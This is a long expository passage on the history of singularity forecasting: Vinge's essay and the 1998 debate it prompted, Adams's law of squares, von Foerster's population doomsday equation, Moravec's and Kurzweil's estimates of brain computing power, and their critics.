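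Strong superhumanity involves more than faster thinking, though Vinge found it hard to say exactly what it would be like. He gave the example of a fast-thinking dog, which Walsh later borrowed: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" Vinge allowed that the result might be different if somebody cleverly rewired the dog first. He complained that many speculations about superintelligence were about the weak kind, and thought the strong kind was a better guide to what the world would be like after the singularity.

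People could understand the ideas of weakly superhuman researchers, given enough time, because people could eventually have had the same ideas. But if the researchers did two thousand years of research in a day, people still could not forecast their work in practice, just as nobody in the Roman Empire could have forecast vaccines and semiconductors. The stronger claim, that people could not understand the results even with an explanation, holds only if the researchers are strongly superhuman.

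Vinge also guesses that strongly superhuman minds would probably exchange thoughts through channels far wider than speech. They might copy and merge parts of themselves, and a single self might grow or shrink to fit the problem. Even a person who became immortal could not stay the same. After a few thousand years, Vinge writes, a mind that never grew would look more like "a repeating tape loop" than a person, while one that did grow might have little sympathy for what it had once been. This makes prediction harder than his analogies with goldfish and flatworms suggest, because people who forecast what others will do at least know how many others there are and that they will remain the same individuals.

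Vinge wrote in the abstract that the human era would end shortly after superhuman intelligence arrived, and in the body of the essay he answered his own question about how bad things could get with "pretty bad". He thought the human race might become physically extinct, and that this might not be the most frightening possibility. Drawing on the ways people treat animals, he imagined minds of human ability serving as parts of larger ones, some of them so devoted to a single task that they would now be considered mentally ill. He doubted that confining a superhuman intelligence, or building rules into it, would be enough to keep people safe. Despite his optimism about technology, he wrote, he would sometimes be more comfortable looking at these events from a thousand years away instead of twenty.

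Vinge also believed that competition would make the singularity impossible to prevent, so he put what hope he had in its early stages. He thought people could still set the initial conditions, as a small push can start an avalanche, although it might not be clear which push was the right one. This advice assumes that people can foresee some of the consequences of their actions, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can foresee anything beyond the singularity.

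### What people would notice beforehand

Vinge made quite specific predictions about the period before the singularity. He expected sceptics about machine intelligence to get good press for some time, because computers less powerful than a brain would be unlikely to match one. Automation would move into higher and higher levels of work, leaving truly productive jobs to a shrinking elite, until the old predictions of technological unemployment came true. Radical ideas would become commonplace sooner. When he began writing in the 1960s, he could easily find ideas that would take decades to reach the general culture. By 1993 the lead seemed to be about eighteen months, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age. The decisive step would probably surprise even the researchers who took it, because their earlier models would have shown no sign of life.

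Vinge spends a long part of the essay arguing for "intelligence amplification", in which computers extend human minds instead of replacing them. He thought this was probably a much easier route than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in producing the human mind, and engineers could build on it without first working out how it functions. He thought someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get a perfect score on any written intelligence test.

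Vinge's suggestions for research included chess tournaments open to teams of people and computers, computer access that did not tie the user to one spot, and software that helped groups think better than their members could separately. A more ambitious suggestion was to link computers directly to the brain. He thought a link carrying even 100 bits per second into the brain would greatly help stroke victims. The optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but using it would require placing a huge number of electrodes extremely precisely. He thought the internet was advancing fastest and might lead to the singularity first.

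Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would prove clearly safer than building AI, but he admitted that it hadn't. An informal reviewer had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". People have also evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a mind designed from scratch might be kinder than one built from a human mind. Vinge was sure only that these projects might give people more options.

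### Critics at the wall

The most thorough test of the claim came five years later. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Robin Hanson, who later became an economics professor, explains that conversations about the singularity tended to wander too widely for anyone to examine it properly, so he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, including Hanson, and Vinge replied to each. A two-week debate followed in September 1998 on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group who hoped to overcome human limits through technology.

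Most people Vinge had met doubted that anyone could build a machine equal to a human mind. These critics mostly accepted that this was possible, but attacked the claim that nobody could know anything about what came next.

Hanson objected to the comparison that people would understand posthumans no better than a goldfish understands people. It assumes that minds can be ranked on a single scale and that none can understand another far above it. But a goldfish fails to understand people because it seems incapable of abstract thought. People can think abstractly, have a general language, and have learned a good deal from several sciences about how minds can work. Groups of people also understand and run systems too complicated for any one member. Hanson concluded that the future gets gradually harder to foresee the further ahead people look, as it always has, and saw no reason to expect a point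 beyond which they could suddenly foresee nothing.

This is a good reply to the claim that superhuman minds would be incomprehensible, but a weaker one to the claim that they would be unpredictable. A person with enough time and paper could check every step the chess computer Deep Blue took to choose a move, but the game would be over long before they finished. Predicting the moves is harder still, since anyone who could do it reliably would play as well as the computer. Even so, people can confidently predict that the computer will beat them.

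Hal Finney (1998), a software developer, made a similar point with insects. A butterfly understands nothing about human society, but its instincts amount to a simple model of the world, and one of them is to avoid large animals. The model works, since some people do try to catch butterflies. Lice and cockroaches do even better and have long lived off people. Finney suggested that people might likewise predict a few simple things about posthumans without knowing what posthumans were thinking.

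Other participants explained where such predictions could come from. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that a forecast can be useful without being certain if it shows that some futures are more probable than others, as polls did before the 1996 American presidential election. The laws of physics rule some things out for everybody, probably including faster-than-light signals, and computer scientists have proved that certain problems are impossible to solve efficiently. Vinge agreed that these were good examples of clear goals that even superhumans could not reach.

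Economics and natural selection may provide further limits. Nick Bostrom argued in his comment that if many independent superintelligent agents competed, economic reasoning would predict some of their behaviour. Suppose two agents start with equal wealth, and one increases it by 5 per cent a year while the other manages 4 per cent. After five centuries the first owns about 120 times as much as the second. A forecaster who knew nothing else about them could say that agents that reinvest heavily will end up with most of the resources.

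This argument holds only if agents really compete, so it fails if one agent takes control early or if they all agree to stop competing. Another member of the list wrote that he was not even sure evolution by selection would still apply to superintelligence, and that nobody who walked on two legs could sensibly speculate about it. Hanson asked what he meant by "sensible". The question was reasonable, because someone who knew nothing about superintelligence would also have no grounds for saying that selection would stop.

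Bostrom thought the goals of a superintelligence might be predictable too, because its makers would choose them unless they made a serious mistake. He also objected that if people could know nothing about the world after the singularity, they would have no reason to try to bring about a good one, because they couldn't tell which actions would help.

Physics and economics leave many questions about the future unanswered, however. A forecaster could correctly predict that posthumans will be limited by the speed of light and will accumulate resources, and still have no idea whether any people will be alive. Bostrom's argument from goals addresses that question, but it works only if the makers give the machine the goals they intended.

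### What Vinge conceded

In his replies, Vinge reduced his position to two points: superhuman intelligence seemed plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and it would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He still found the "mild form" of his claim very credible. He intuitively favoured the strong form as well, but had no decisive argument for it. Over the previous five or ten years, he had found a more level-headed view like Hanson's increasingly plausible.

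On that view, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's. People are conscious of only a small part of what their brains do, and they rely on the rest for things like creativity. A superhuman might similarly make decisions with a more or less human conscious mind, supported by an enormously better unconscious. Such a being is much easier to imagine than a god. Vinge thought it would be rather like a person with "extraordinarily good 'intuition'".

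Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" had stopped many intelligent people from thinking about the subject, and that Vinge's fans even scolded others for trying. He asked Vinge to rebuke those fans. Vinge replied mildly that he enjoyed speculating about superhumans himself, and that if the change came slowly, "it is a matter of life and death that we do so".

The milder wording mostly satisfied Hanson, who then turned to timing. Many people would accept that our descendants a billion years from now may be impossible to imagine, but Vinge seemed to expect a change of that size within a few years of the first superhuman machines. Hanson took the comparison with evolution to mean that progress speeds up as the processors that do the thinking get faster, and he objected that history doesn't fit this. Progress had sped up enormously over the previous hundred thousand years although human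 brains ran no faster, and the rate of progress hadn't changed much in the twentieth century even as computers became far faster.

Finney answered that computers might so far have supplied too little of the world's thinking power to matter, and that they could provide most of it within a few decades. Hanson replied that even then, growth might mean a doubling every two years (about 41 per cent a year), and he was not sure that was fast enough for Vinge. The dispute is relevant to foresight because people can correct their forecasts during a change that takes decades, but not during one that takes a month.

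Another participant, Mike Lorrey, suggested that the singularity was really a horizon. People who amplified their own intelligence would see further as they advanced, so the future would never become incomprehensible to them. Vinge agreed that it would look this way to someone who became superhuman. He still preferred the word "singularity" because the change might be as great as the difference between a chimpanzee and a person, and because "horizon" suggests that the traveller remains the same person. A child develops from an embryo, he pointed out, but the change is too large to describe as an embryo travelling toward a horizon. Vinge thus conceded that the limit on foresight depends on the observer and applies to people who stay as they are.

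By then Hanson had given up on having the focused debate about a definite theory that he had hoped for. He decided that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". This summary leaves out the claim about understanding, but is otherwise a fair account of what Vinge had been willing to defend.

Vinge kept using the strong version in public. He told Blaschke in 2003 that the world after the singularity would be "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side", and that his opinions had not substantially changed. When Hanson later published an article on the economics of the singularity, Vinge praised its "spectacular insights" but added, in a response Hanson quotes, that some weirdness necessarily got into the latter part. But the arguments in the 1998 debate support only the mild version, that people probably could not predict what superhuman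 minds would invent or how they would live, but might still predict some of the limits on what those minds could do.

### If no singularity comes

Vinge never regarded the singularity as certain, and in 1993 he described what people would see if it was not coming. At a workshop held the year before by the computer company Thinking Machines, most participants had thought computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's raw power. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. If the minority was right, Vinge expected hardware to stop improving in the early 2000s, because people would fail to automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. The world would have some very powerful machines, but none would ever wake up. Progress would end, although the period would look like a golden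 age.

By 1998 Vinge thought software was the more likely obstacle. He proposed a half-serious law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", in which the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of computing power would add the same amount to software's effectiveness, so a millionfold increase, or about twenty doublings, would add only twenty times that amount. Vinge said he was not claiming this was true, but it resembles the pattern in the survey that Thorstad later cited against an intelligence explosion.

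He also proposed a way to tell which future was coming. If programmers kept building large systems by conventional engineering, he would bet on the law. If they turned to unpredictable methods closer to biology, and people began to describe the most powerful systems in terms suited to animals, the singularity was probably on its way. Today's strongest AI systems are much closer to the second description, because they are neural networks, which engineers train on examples instead of programming step by step.

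Vinge considered the possibility that no singularity would occur in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), a talk for the Long Now Foundation, which encourages people to think in terms of thousands of years. He said that events after a singularity are as unimaginable to people as opera is to a flatworm, which makes long-term thinking impractical in such a future, almost by definition. But if the singularity failed to happen, he thought, planning more than fifty years ahead might be very useful. He still considered a singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe, though two years earlier he had called it "not at all a sure thing" and added that it could itself be catastrophic.

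The talk describes an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which a feedback loop slows technological progress. Programmers fail to make use of more powerful hardware, and their largest projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Customers then stop asking for faster chips, manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law ends without reaching any physical barrier. Research on new materials also stagnates, partly for lack of better computers. In the scenario's 2040, elderly nerds wander around retirement homes asking where the singularity is. Vinge had joked in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge, 2005) that naive programmers might be relieved by such a standstill because they would have time to do things properly.

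He sketched three longer futures from there. In one, the great powers return to the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, which ends in war. In another, population falls peacefully, everyone becomes prosperous, and civilisation lasts for tens of thousands of years. In the third, disasters repeatedly bring down civilisation and people rebuild it, helped by archaeologists and programmers who recover useful code from old software. Vinge found these cycles much more plausible than the second future, though he said that people know almost nothing about how deep or long they would be.

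Vinge often said "Who knows?" in the talk, so he found a future without superhuman minds hard to predict too, though for a different reason. People could understand everything in it, but they have only one history to learn from. The Long Now Foundation (2007) reports that this single, "perilously narrow" experiment was his main worry. He therefore recommended self-sufficient settlements away from the earth, which would make it more likely that someone survived a disaster. Over the centuries, hundreds or thousands of separate societies could also compare by radio what had worked and what had nearly killed them. He thought space settlement would probably be important after a singularity too, but did not try to say how.

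## Growth curves that were extended to a date

Forecasters usually date the singularity by picking a quantity with a long record, fitting a curve to it, and extending the curve until it reaches a value that seems decisive. Each of these choices can move the date by decades. In the earliest example, which is older than the electronic computer, changing the units moves the date by centuries.

### Henry Adams and the square roots of history

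In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling of coal output, and five years later he extended it to human thought. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) counts him as an overlooked forerunner of the singularity's proponents.

In an essay dated 1 January 1909 and published posthumously in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, Adams (1909) divided history into phases, by analogy with ice, water and steam. He supposed that thought moves faster in each phase according to a "law of squares", so the length of each phase in years is the square root of the length of the one before. He dated the Mechanical Phase from 1600, the time of Galileo and Bacon, to 1900, when the discovery of radium was alarming physicists. Since that phase lasted 300 years, the Religious Phase before it would have lasted 300 squared, or 90,000 years. The Electric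 Phase after it would last about seventeen and a half years, until 1917, and an Ethereal Phase would last about four more, bringing thought to "the limit of its possibilities" in 1921.

Adams knew that the end of the Mechanical Phase was debatable, so he also tried extending it by a hundred years. The phases then last 400, 20 and about 4.5 years, and the series ends around 2025. He called the effect on the last term "negligible". The Ethereal Phase does grow by only a few months, but the final date moves by more than a century.

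The rule has a worse problem, which is that the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Three hundred years are also 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 months is 60 months, or five years, instead of seventeen. Adams's method gives a different end of history for every unit:

| Unit | Electric Phase | Ethereal Phase | End of the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 5 years | 8 months | 1905 |
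| Years | 17 years | 4 years | 1921 |
| Decades | 55 years | 23 years | 1978 |
| Centuries | 173 years | 132 years | 2205 |

The series also doesn't have to end where Adams ended it. Repeated square roots of a number above 1 approach 1 but never fall below it. The Ethereal Phase would be followed by phases of about 2, 1.4 and 1.2 years, and then by an endless run of phases lasting about a year each, so infinitely many phases could never fit into a finite time.

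Adams offered all this tentatively. "It may well be!" he wrote of 1921, and he left it to physicists to find the proper formula. He was also unsure what would follow. Thought might settle into a long stationary period, or people might gain control of cosmic forces, with results as surprising as the change of water into vapour.

### A formula for the number of people

Half a century later, three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois had better data and an actual mechanism. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, started from the usual view that crowding slows a population down. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their numbers level off. People, however, can communicate and form coalitions. If they cooperate well enough, the whole of humanity is in effect one player in a game against nature, and a larger population may play it better. The authors therefore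 let the growth rate a rise with the population N:

dN/dt = aN, where a = a₀N^(1/k)

The solution is

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

When k is 1, this is the ordinary hyperbola, which becomes infinite at the date t₀. The authors fitted the three constants to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and got

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

The 0.87 corresponds to 13 November, the 317th day of the year. But the paper gives a margin of error of five and a half years either way, so the data were compatible with the curve reaching infinity at any time from 2021 to 2032. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen pointed to this margin when Gibbs (2026) asked him about the prediction for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*.

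For 1960, the formula works out as follows. There are 66.87 years left, and 66.87 raised to the power 0.99 is about 64.1. Dividing 1.79 × 10¹¹ by 64.1 gives 2.79 billion people. The actual figure was about 3 billion, so the formula was 7 per cent low, which is also its typical error across the 24 estimates. The same calculation for other years gives:

| Year | Formula, billions | Record, billions |
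|---|---|---|
| 1804 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 1927 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 2011 | 11.6 | 7 |
| 2024 | 63 | 8.2 |
| 13 November 2026 | no value | about 8.3 |

For a generation after the paper came out, the real population was larger than the formula predicted. According to Willms in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, it was still larger in 1994, halfway to the supposed doomsday. After that, the formula's predictions rose increasingly far above the actual population.

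The assumption behind the formula had failed much earlier. Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that population growth peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper appeared. The formula requires the growth rate to keep rising, from about 1.5 per cent a year in 1960 to 3 per cent in 1994. The actual rate peaked at a little over 2 per cent and had fallen back to about 1.5 by 1994. The total population stayed close to the curve because growth was first faster than the formula predicted and then slower. Anyone who checked only the total would have thought the forecast was still accurate thirty years after its assumption had failed.

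People began having fewer children. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for that choice. This is a fair criticism of the equation, but less fair to the paper, whose last page discusses how to hold the population steady with a "peoplo-stat", by analogy with a thermostat. This would require cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, and the average family to slightly more than two children. The birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960, and the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts fertility at 2.25 births per woman. The paper had mentioned laws and heavy taxes on large families, but most countries made these reductions without them. Rocha's *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) argues that von Foerster never believed in the doomsday and expected some such control to develop.

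The world had about 8.3 billion people when the date arrived last month, by the count in TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026). The United Nations (2024) expects a peak of around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, half a century later than the peak Yakovenko expects.

Von Foerster and his colleagues also enjoyed running the formula backward, which puts the first human being, a population of one, about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They calculated that Charlemagne, with the data of his time, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These margins measure how precisely the data fix the curve's constants, on the assumption that population goes on following the curve. The narrower margins did not make the forecast more reliable, and the predicted event did not happen.

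The population loop broke because people stopped having more children as they grew richer, so additional wealth no longer produced additional inventors at the old rate. The blogger Scott Alexander, in an essay that SSC Podcast (2019) recorded, suggests that AI could repair the loop, because money can buy more machines even where it does not lead to more births. The machines would have to be able to invent, and the next group of forecasters tried to work out when they would have enough computing power to do so.

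### From the retina to the whole brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, needed to estimate how much computing a brain does. Nobody could measure this directly, so in his 1988 book *Mind Children* he began with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understood it unusually well, and robot vision programs already did part of what it does, picking out edges and movement in an image.

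His 1998 article *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* sets out the calculation in its simplest form:

1. The retina reports on about a million small regions of the image, about ten times a second, which makes ten million detections a second.
2. A vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each comparable detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second.
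3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions a second.

The first two steps are reasonably solid. The third assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much useful computing per cubic millimetre as the retina. Moravec had been less sure of this in 1988. The brain has 100,000 times the retina's volume but only about 1,000 times as many neurons, because those in the retina are small and tightly packed. He compromised on a factor of 10,000, which gave 10¹³ calculations a second.

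Moravec then extrapolated the falling price of computing. In 1988 he expected a $10 million supercomputer to match the brain by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to do so by 2030. Ten years later his estimate of the brain's computing power was ten times higher, but he expected cheap machines to match it sooner, in the 2020s, because computers had begun improving faster. In the 1990s their power for a given price was doubling about every year.

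Suppose a $1,000 computer in 1998 could carry out 500 million instructions a second. Computers at that price would need to become 200,000 times as fast to reach 10¹⁴ instructions a second, which takes between seventeen and eighteen doublings. They would get there in about 2016 if their speed doubled every year, 2024 if it doubled every eighteen months, and 2033 if it doubled every two years.

In this method, the date depends little on the estimate of the brain's computing power. If Moravec's estimate was wrong by a factor of ten, the date moves by just over three doublings, or three to seven years. If it was wrong by a factor of a thousand, the date moves by ten doublings. Kurzweil later relied on the same arithmetic when critics told him that the brain was more complicated than he thought. It is a good answer as long as the doublings continue and computers lack only speed.

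Moravec defended that second condition by arguing that AI had disappointed people for decades mainly because its programs ran on very weak machines. From about 1960 to 1990, falling prices gave more researchers their own computers, but a typical AI program still had only about a million instructions a second, which he compared to the brainpower of an insect. Results improved in the 1990s, when the power available to each program rose. He rated Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, at the equivalent of 3 trillion instructions a second, about a thirtieth of his figure for a human brain. But chess is a favourable case, because a program can use extra speed directly to look further ahead. Nobody in 1998 knew what program would let a faster machine do most of what people do.

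### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil treated the falling price of computing as one instance of a much more general pattern, which he called the law of accelerating returns. He presented it in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, in a long essay in 2001, and in *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005.

The law is an answer to the objection that nobody should extend the steep part of a technology's growth curve very far. A single technology usually follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then slowly again as it nears its limits. Kurzweil agreed, but he held that when one technology levels off, another takes over, and that the succession of them keeps growing exponentially. Fisher and Severini quote his phrase for this, "a cascade of S-curves".

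His best evidence is a chart of how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation, since about 1900. This is a better measure than the number of transistors on a chip because it also applies to machines without transistors. The chart covers five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits, the only one Moore's law describes.

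If each technology made computing a hundred times cheaper before levelling off, five in succession would make it ten billion times cheaper. On a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same amount, the five S-curves would together form a nearly straight line. But the line stays nearly straight only if each new technology is ready when the old one levels off. If the sixth arrived twenty years late, the chart would be flat for those twenty years.

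Kurzweil gave two reasons to expect the next technology on time. As an old method approaches its limits, there is more to gain from finding a new one, so more people look for it. And engineers use the results of each stage to build the next, as when they design chips on computers. His 2001 essay puts the second reason into equations. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, V the computing power that a dollar buys, and N the amount spent. With constants p and q,

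V = pW

dW/dt = qNV

More knowledge makes computing cheaper, and computing adds to knowledge in proportion to how much of it people buy. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = pqNW. If spending, N, stays constant, knowledge, W, grows exponentially. If spending itself grows exponentially, the percentage growth rate of W keeps rising, which produces a double exponential, a curve that bends upward even on a logarithmic scale. Kurzweil saw this bend in his data. He wrote that the price of computing had taken about three years to halve at the start of the twentieth century and only one year at its end.

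Critics can question the method's assumption, which Solomonoff's model shares, that knowledge will keep growing in proportion to the computing used. The equations also leave out the growing difficulty of research that Thorstad describes.

In October 2005, a reader using the name "abb1" raised a simpler doubt in a comment on *Singularity draft review*, the economist John Quiggin's (2005) review of Kurzweil's book. If the trend can't continue forever, abb1 asked, why expect it to continue for another thirty years, or even five minutes? Tyler Emerson, defending the book, replied that a century of data over five technologies put the burden of proof on the doubters. He added that the physical limits are extremely far away. The physicist Seth Lloyd had calculated that a one-kilogram computer could in principle perform about 10⁵⁰ calculations a second.

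At one doubling a year, it would take well over a century to get from the power of a human brain to Lloyd's limit, so the general limits of physics would not stop Kurzweil's curve before his predicted dates. But Lloyd's figure describes what perfectly arranged matter could do, and it is no reason to think that engineers will find that arrangement on schedule. Emerson said that Kurzweil was most confident in carbon nanotube circuits as a sixth technology. Two decades later, the fastest AI computers still use silicon chips. Emerson thought such trends were more useful for seeing the general direction than for dating the singularity.

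### Two thresholds, 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil also estimated the brain's computing speed. In 1999 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second on each connection, to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. This is 200 times Moravec's 1998 estimate, because Kurzweil counted everything the connections do, whether or not an efficient program would need it. In 2005 he reported several estimates of 10¹⁴ or 10¹⁵, made using Moravec's approach, and used 10¹⁶ to be conservative.

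In the 1999 book's forecast, a supercomputer matches the computing power of one brain in 2009, and a $4,000 machine does so in 2019. By 2029, $1,000 buys the power of a thousand brains. The computing power a dollar buys therefore grows 4,000-fold from 2019 to 2029, which is about twelve doublings in ten years.

Kurzweil also forecast when the software would be ready. *Thoughts on 'The Singularity'* (2005) quotes a summary in which he says that $1,000 of hardware would match the brain by 2020 but that "the software will take longer, to around 2030". He expected the software to come largely from studying the brain. The resolution of brain scanners was also improving exponentially, and he thought that by the late 2020s scientists would have working models of every brain region and engineers could then use the same principles in machines. He predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing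 test, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone.

Kurzweil used a different calculation to date the singularity to 2045. He assumed 10¹⁶ calculations a second for one brain and rounded the population up to 10¹⁰, which gives 10²⁶ a second for all human brains together. On his curve, $1,000 buys that much computing by the mid-2040s. He assumed the world would by then spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000. The machines built in a single year would therefore have a billion times the capacity of all human brains today. He considered this change profound enough to be called the singularity.

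Nothing special happens to the curve in that year. A double exponential, like an ordinary one, never becomes infinite. Kurzweil's equations would produce an infinity only if spending rose in proportion to knowledge (W), since dW/dt would then depend on the square of W, roughly as in Solomonoff's loop. Kurzweil said in a radio interview, quoted by abb1, that the growth in computing "doesn't become infinite but it does become vast".

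The date therefore depends on how much computing counts as vast. In the same book, Kurzweil expected the computing power built in a year to equal that of all human brains by the early 2030s, but he did not call this the singularity because he thought the expansion of intelligence was too small. Getting from 10¹⁶ calculations per $1,000 in 2020 to 10²⁶ in 2045 takes about 33 doublings, or one every nine months. At that pace, the singularity would have fallen in about 2037 if the threshold had been a million times all human brains instead of the round number of a billion, and in about 2053 if it had been a trillion.

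Kurzweil also wrote of the "knee of the curve", the point where exponential growth becomes explosive. This point is an artifact of how the chart is drawn. An exponential curve has the same shape everywhere, so changing the vertical scale moves the knee to a different year. A chart that ended in 1950, drawn to fill the page, would have seemed to turn sharply upward at about 1940.

Kurzweil's best-known statement of the law has a similar weakness. He wrote in the 2001 essay that the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He assumed that the rate of progress doubles every decade. Counting each decade at the rate reached by its end gives 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + ... + 1,024), or 20,460 years. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is about 14,800. The arithmetic is correct, but a "year of progress" is hard to define for anything other than computers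 and a few other technologies with a price per unit of output.

### Who chooses the milestones

Kurzweil plotted the major events of natural and human history to show that the law covers more than computers. The chart runs from the origin of life through the first mammals and stone tools to printing and the computer. It plots the time between each event and the next against how long ago the event happened, with both axes logarithmic. The points fall close to a straight line, and the gaps between events shrink from hundreds of millions of years to a few decades.

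The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis had collected many of the lists of milestones that Kurzweil used, but drew a different conclusion. He objected in a 2002 article and in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that the importance of an event is a matter of judgement, and that people judge recent events in much finer detail than remote ones.

The effect can be strong enough to produce the whole chart. A historian might remember as many turning points from the last ten years as from the ninety before them, and as many from those ninety as from the nine hundred before that. The gaps in this historian's list would shrink steadily toward the present, even if the true rate of change had always been the same. A historian with the same habits in the year 1500 would have produced the same straight line, with the gaps vanishing in 1500. Such a line represents a hyperbola whose singularity falls at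 about the date when the historian made the list.

Kurzweil had anticipated the charge of choosing events to suit himself. In the 2005 book he combined fifteen lists by different people and institutions, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same trend in all of them. This shows that he didn't pick the events himself, but it doesn't answer Modis's other point, because all fifteen compilers were looking back from about the same time. Some of the acceleration in the chart must be real, since nothing in the first billion years of life compares with what people did in the last ten thousand. But the chart can't show how much of it is real, or whether it is still going on.

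Modis also applied the S-curve to the cascade. The first half of an S-curve is almost exponential, so data from that half can't show whether growth will continue or level off. When he fitted an S-curve to his milestones, the midpoint fell around the end of the twentieth century, which would mean that people born mid-century lived through the fastest change there will ever be. Kurzweil answered that the limits exist but lie far beyond the singularity. For computing, he could cite physical calculations such as Lloyd's. He had nothing comparable for the growth of complexity in general, and Modis had no physical reason for putting the midpoint in his own lifetime.

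### Computers without programs

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed the software half of the forecast in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), published in *Technology Review*. They accepted that hardware might well keep improving, but pointed out that the law of accelerating returns describes the past and could stop holding. They argued that building a mind would require a scientific understanding of human thought, and that this kind of science does not advance exponentially.

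They expected it to slow down because of what they called the complexity brake. The more scientists learn about a natural system, the more special cases they find, and the more detailed their theories have to become. The brain was their main example. Evolution has refined each of its structures over millions of years for a particular purpose, so progress on one region may not help much with the next. A computer a thousand times as fast would not supply the missing theory. AI programs of the time also tended to be brittle. A chess program could beat the world champion but do nothing else.

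Kurzweil replied the same month in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. He answered the complaint that his law was not a law of physics by saying that the laws of thermodynamics also describe the predictable behaviour of a system whose parts are unpredictable. The comparison is too generous to his law, because physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from the motion of its molecules, but nobody has derived the price of computing from the behaviour of engineers.

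Kurzweil had better evidence on software. A report to the American president had described a standard planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988. By 2003 it took about a minute, which was 43 million times faster. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000, so software had sometimes improved much faster than hardware. But this was one kind of problem, with an exact definition and an answer that was easy to check, and Allen and Greaves were talking about problems that nobody had managed to define.

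Kurzweil used the genome to estimate how complex the brain's design is. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes of information, much of it repetitive, and he estimated that it would compress to about 50 million bytes, of which perhaps half concern the brain. A design that fits into 25 million bytes is no more complicated than many existing programs. The trillions of connections in an adult brain must therefore come from learning and a few rules applied over and over. The size of the genome does limit how much has to be specified in advance. It helps less in working out the rules, because the genome describes how to grow a brain inside a living body, and the 25 million bytes mean nothing without cells to read them.

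Neither side foresaw the route researchers took. They trained large neural networks on enormous amounts of text and other data, without the theory of human thought that Allen and Greaves considered necessary or Kurzweil's detailed models of every region of the brain. The outcome fits better with Moravec's old suspicion that much of what AI lacked was computing power.

### Whether cheaper computing takes over the economy

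In his 2005 review, Quiggin accepted nearly all of Kurzweil's claims about hardware. He made fun of the rest of the book, especially Kurzweil's daily regime of anti-ageing pills, but thought the appeal to Moore's law worth taking seriously. He agreed that computing would probably become a thousand times cheaper in twenty years, but questioned how much difference that would make.

The answer turns on what economists call the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which people buy more of something when its price falls by 1 per cent. If the price P falls and the elasticity is a constant e, the total amount spent is proportional to P^(1 − e). Take ten halvings of the price, which make computing 1,024 times cheaper, and suppose that it starts at 5 per cent of an economy whose total size stays the same:

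| Elasticity | Computing bought | Total spending | Share of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 256 times as much | a quarter | 1.25% |
| 1 | 1,024 times as much | unchanged | 5% |
| 1.2 | 4,096 times as much | 4 times | 20% |

In the first case, computers do much the same things as before, very fast and almost for free. Their contribution to growth dwindles, and the economy grows at the pace of its other industries, which Quiggin thought was slowing down. In the last case, computing spreads into one industry after another, and each begins to improve at the pace of Moore's law. His example was telecommunications, where productivity had grown by 4 or 5 per cent a year for decades, and then by about 70 per cent a year once the industry became digital around 1990. A few years of such growth in the whole economy would not quite be Kurzweil's singularity, he wrote, but would make most economic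 calculations irrelevant.

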